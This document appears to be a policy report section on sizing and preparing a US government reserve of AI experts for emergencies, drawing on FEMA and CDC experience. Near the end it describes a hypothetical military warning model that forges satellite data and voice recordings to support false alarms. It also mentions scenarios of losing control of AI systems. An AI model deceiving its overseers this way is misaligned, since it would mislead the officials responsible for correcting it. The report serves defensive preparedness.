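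The argument about current skills assumes that people who work on the newest models will join, but FEMA's experience gives some reason to doubt this. FEMA has on-call reservists who help run aid programs after disasters. In 2018 they had no guarantee of getting their regular jobs back, and most were retirees or recent graduates, according to Lincoln Daily News. Such people may be very good at disaster work, but an AI reserve on the same terms could fill up with researchers who are between jobs. By contrast, members of the disaster medical teams, who have a legal right to return to work, mostly hold ordinary hospital and clinic jobs. OPM should check who is applying before it assumes that the reserve's skills are current.

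Flexibility is probably the best of the four reasons. A government may need an expert in both AI and biology only once in several years, and keeping that person on a roster is much cheaper than keeping them on the payroll. The institute's interviewees said that people with deep knowledge of two such fields are extremely rare. They also said that specialists from different fields usually need longer than a crisis lasts to develop a shared technical language, so the government has to find people who know both fields early.

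A badly planned roster loses this advantage. When ASPR set its 2018 target for the disaster medical reserve, it did not consider who would treat children. Officials told GAO this was unnecessary because the teams only stabilize patients and move them elsewhere, but ASPR acknowledged a shortage of pediatric care in disasters in its budget request for 2020.

A prepared reserve can respond faster than a government can hire permanent staff, but this advantage doesn't apply to staff it has already hired. In 2001, officers from the EIS, a standing corps, reached Washington within 24 hours of a call, faster than the usual standard for the reserve disaster medical teams. Both are fast because they prepare in advance, so speed is a reason to prepare early but doesn't favor a reserve over a corps.

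These points favor a small corps for the first days of an emergency and a reserve for rare skills and unusually busy periods. CDC chose this combination after Ebola, with 18 full-time responders and more than 400 staff on call. A small AI corps could secure the failing model's records and arrange logins while the reservists were still traveling. It would also give the government people who can judge what the reservists and their employers recommend.

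A corps can shrink quickly, however, which would also weaken the reserve that depends on it. More than 4,300 employees left FEMA in fiscal year 2025, 55% more than the year before, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). FEMA had cut staff without first working out how many people it needed.

### How a full roster can be useless

Armies have often had units that were ready only on paper. In *Get Real on Military Readiness*, published in War on the Rocks, a former head of the US Navy's Fleet Forces Command complains that people treat readiness as a yes-or-no matter. In *Military Readiness* (1995), the political scientist Richard Betts divides it into three questions: ready for when, for what, and with what?

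A government with a fixed budget can have a few people ready now or more people ready later, so it has to decide when it will need them. In *'Just in Case' versus 'Just in Time'*, Galvin (2023) describes an army that has 15 brigades and needs ten for its war plans. It can keep ten fully ready and neglect the other five, or it can modernize the five and let the ten slip to 80% readiness, so that they need 30 days to deploy. The better choice depends on how soon a war is likely.

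OPM has a similar choice between a short list of cleared, practiced experts and a long list of people who have only agreed to help. Anyone on the long list who needs a new clearance may wait more than six months, which would be too late for a two-month crisis but could still leave time to help in one that lasted a year.

Deciding what a reserve should prepare for is harder with AI than with hurricanes. Governments can prepare for the wrong version of even a familiar danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out that pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

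That paper rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, against a wide range of AI emergencies. It concluded that governments could seldom use these capabilities in time without preparing them first. In some cases where people lost control of an AI system, the response needed 12 of the 13, so lacking any one of those 12 could make it fail. The ratings are only illustrative, because the paper rated just 13 of the 65 capabilities it listed, each at most twice.

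The seven emergencies that the Institute for Law & AI describes give a rough guide to recruiting. They range from a stolen model with biological design skills to a military warning system that produces false evidence. All seven call for people who evaluate models and try to make them fail, six call for safety researchers, and only one calls for specialists in risk governance. OPM could therefore recruit evaluators first without having to predict which kind of emergency will occur. It should still look for scenarios from other groups, because a single set can overrepresent one kind of threat. For example, 12 of the 15 national scenarios that once guided US emergency planning involved terrorism.

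A reserve can have a full roster and still be useless, so planners also need to ask "with what". The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness* uses Betts's example of a combat brigade that gets the highest rating but cannot leave for 90 days because no ships or aircraft are available to carry it. Task Force Smith, a US Army unit, had the opposite problem in 1950. It was ready to go from Japan to Korea but was not ready to fight when it got there. An AI reserve needs logins, computing power and access to the model and its records, much as the doctors at the New Orleans airport needed ventilators.

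Individual skill is also not enough. An army can train every platoon and company well and still have a brigade that has never practiced as a whole.

FEMA's roster was misleading in another way. Field managers requested people based on whether the agency's computer system listed them as "qualified" or as trainees. GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* reports that, after the disasters of 2017 and 2018, managers in one field office said 20 of their "qualified" staff could not do basic tasks, such as getting into the program's information system. Staff in all 14 of GAO's focus groups on the subject described similar problems, and staff in ten also described colleagues who had the skills but not the label. Focus groups cannot show how common these errors were, but OPM would be wise to test people instead of relying on course certificates.

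The US Army rates a unit separately on its people, their training, its equipment and the condition of that equipment, and the lowest of the four usually becomes the overall rating. It would help if OPM rated a reserve the same way on its people, clearances, joint practice and access to models. A reserve with 60 excellent members and no way to see a company's records would get the lowest rating. OPM should also publish the underlying numbers, because categories can hide differences between units. Betts noticed that units with 90% and 100% of their people both got the top rating, while a unit with 89% did not.

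### How many experts to enroll

A simple model, here with invented inputs, can help estimate how large the reserve should be. If six AI incidents happen in an average year and each needs 20 experts for two months, then on average one incident is under way at any time (6 × 2/12 = 1) and 20 experts are busy.

Twenty experts would not always be enough, even though the average need is 20, because incidents sometimes overlap. If incidents happen independently of each other and at a steady average rate, they follow a Poisson process. The probability that exactly *k* incidents are under way is then e<sup>−1</sup>/*k*!, where e is about 2.718. There would be no incident 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, two 18%, and three or more 8%.

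Twenty experts can handle one incident, so they would fall short about 26% of the time. Forty would fall short about 8% of the time, and 60 about 2%. The second group of 20 reduces the risk by 18 percentage points and the third by only six, so each further group adds less protection.

These figures count only experts who can come. If half of those called can come, OPM needs a roster of 80 people to get 40 experts, or 120 to get 60. Half is a reasonable assumption, because in eight major disasters in 2017 and 2018, between 18% and 48% of the FEMA staff listed as available declined to go. ASPR is more cautious and wants 85 people on a roster for every 35 it sends.

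Doubling the roster gives the right number only on average. If each person has an independent 50% chance of being available, a roster of 80 will yield fewer than 40 experts nearly half the time. OPM would need about 96 people to be 95% sure of getting at least 40.

Six incidents a year would take 240 months of expert work, or three months a year from each member of an 80-person roster, and few employers would accept that. A standing corps of 20 could handle about three of the six incidents, because it would spend two months on each one and then wait an average of two months for the next. Each reservist would then serve about six weeks a year.

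OPM could try to raise turnout by making service compulsory, but this may drive people away. FEMA reservists have 24 hours to answer a call, and FEMA can dismiss them if they decline three times in a year. Officials told GAO that many experienced reservists left when FEMA required more days of service in 2012, though some also resented being moved to more junior positions. CDC's system, in which members choose their on-call months in advance, may get more reliable answers from fewer people.

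### When one crisis causes many incidents

The estimate fails if incidents have a common cause. A hidden flaw in one popular model could cause trouble at a hospital, a bank and a power company in the same week. The next table shows the share of time when there would be too few experts if incidents were grouped into crises. The average is still six incidents a year, so the average number of busy experts is still 20.

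| Experts able to come | Six separate incidents | Two crises of three incidents | One crisis of six incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 8% | 28% | 15% |
| 60 | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| 120 | Less than 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

In the last column, adding 20 experts to a group of 40 does not reduce the time spent short of staff, because a crisis of six incidents needs 120. The extra 20 would still be useful, since they could handle one more incident. An official who looked only at the yearly average would see no difference between the three columns and might think 40 was plenty in each.

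Turnout also tends to fall when crises come close together. When three hurricanes struck in close succession in 2017, the share of available FEMA staff who declined to go rose from 30% for Harvey to 43% for Irma and 48% for Maria. Officials blamed tiredness and the harsh conditions in Puerto Rico. When Maria hit, 18 of FEMA's 23 specialist groups had no more than a quarter of their staff free. In 2024, Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck less than two weeks apart, and GAO reports that by November only 4% of FEMA's disaster workforce was available.

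If only a quarter of an AI reserve could come, OPM would need a roster of 480 to get 120 experts, and it may not find that many suitable people. But related incidents may need fewer experts than the table assumes. If the same flaw caused all six incidents, one team could find it while the others concentrated on repairs. The government would still have to decide which victims wait, and it should write rules for this before a crisis, as the EU has for its Cybersecurity Reserve.

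FEMA partly fills such gaps by borrowing volunteers from other federal agencies and hiring people near the disaster, about 4,000 of each in 2017. This would work less well for AI, because someone with a few days' training can help a family apply for aid but cannot diagnose a failing model. Such helpers could still handle travel, passes and records for the experts.

Congress could at least make sure it hears about a shortage. Under the U.S. Code, HHS has 30 days to notify the relevant committees after it determines that the disaster medical reserve is too small for an emergency. A similar rule for the AI reserve would cost very little.

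### Skills that go out of date

People who left the EIS long ago can still be useful, partly because an epidemiologist's basic methods change slowly. An EIS officer today would recognize every step of the 1955 investigation of Cutter's polio vaccine.

AI improves so fast that knowledge of a particular model may lose much of its value within a year. AI experts also change jobs so often that a list of who works where can be out of date within a few months, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

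OPM will need to update its records of reservists as their jobs and clearances change. Someone it enrolled as a model tester may since have become a manager, and a contractor who has not had access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance. Yearly checks suit military reservists but are probably too infrequent for this group.

Other skills should last much longer. An investigator has to preserve records, isolate a faulty system without shutting down a hospital, rule out ordinary software errors and tell officials how sure the team is. A standing corps can become very good at these tasks, but without regular access to new models, its members' expertise will gradually go out of date.

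Two-year terms like those of the EIS would help keep a corps up to date. If a 20-person corps replaced half its members each year, and those who left stayed on call for two years, the reserve would soon have 20 people who knew both government procedure and fairly recent models. But the corps would have to recruit often, which agencies already find difficult.

OPM could test members' skills every six months by hiding a fault in a recent model and asking them to find it. Members who can no longer do this might move to other roles, such as advising officials.

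### Using AI to investigate AI

AI systems could do some of the experts' work. They can search large volumes of records, write tests and try thousands of inputs that might trigger a fault. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results already had help from AI models.

Even a moderate saving of time would greatly reduce the number of experts the reserve needs. In the invented example with six separate incidents, if AI tools let each team finish in one month instead of two, 20 experts would fall short about 9% of the time, about as often as 40 experts without the tools.

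The AI system doing the investigating may be unreliable too. In the Institute for Law & AI's scenario about a military warning system, the model supports false alarms with forged satellite data and fake voice recordings. Investigators could not accept its account of what went wrong. Another copy would have the same fault, and a newer model from the same company might have inherited it through shared training data or methods.

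A competitor's model would be more independent, but a company is unlikely to send its confidential records to a competitor. The government could keep the records from the competitor by running the model on government computers. Trump's June 2026 memorandum may make that easier, because it calls for advanced models from several vendors and for high-security computing facilities, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Small Wars Journal reports that the computing plans also include an AI test range. These resources are meant mainly for ordinary national security work, so officials would have to reserve some capacity for emergencies.

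Investigators can trust AI tools more for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a tool finds an input that makes the suspect model ignore an attack, an expert can check the result by trying the same input. If the tool finds nothing, the expert cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor. AI tools could therefore shorten the search for a cause, but people would still have to decide whether a hospital or power company can safely turn its system back on.

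The tools may also be unavailable when the reserve needs them most. If the government suspends a popular model because it is dangerous, investigators who rely on that model lose it too. OPM could keep an older, well-tested model on government computers as a backup. It could also run two exercises a year, one with AI tools and one without, and use the difference in how long they take to decide how many extra people to enroll.
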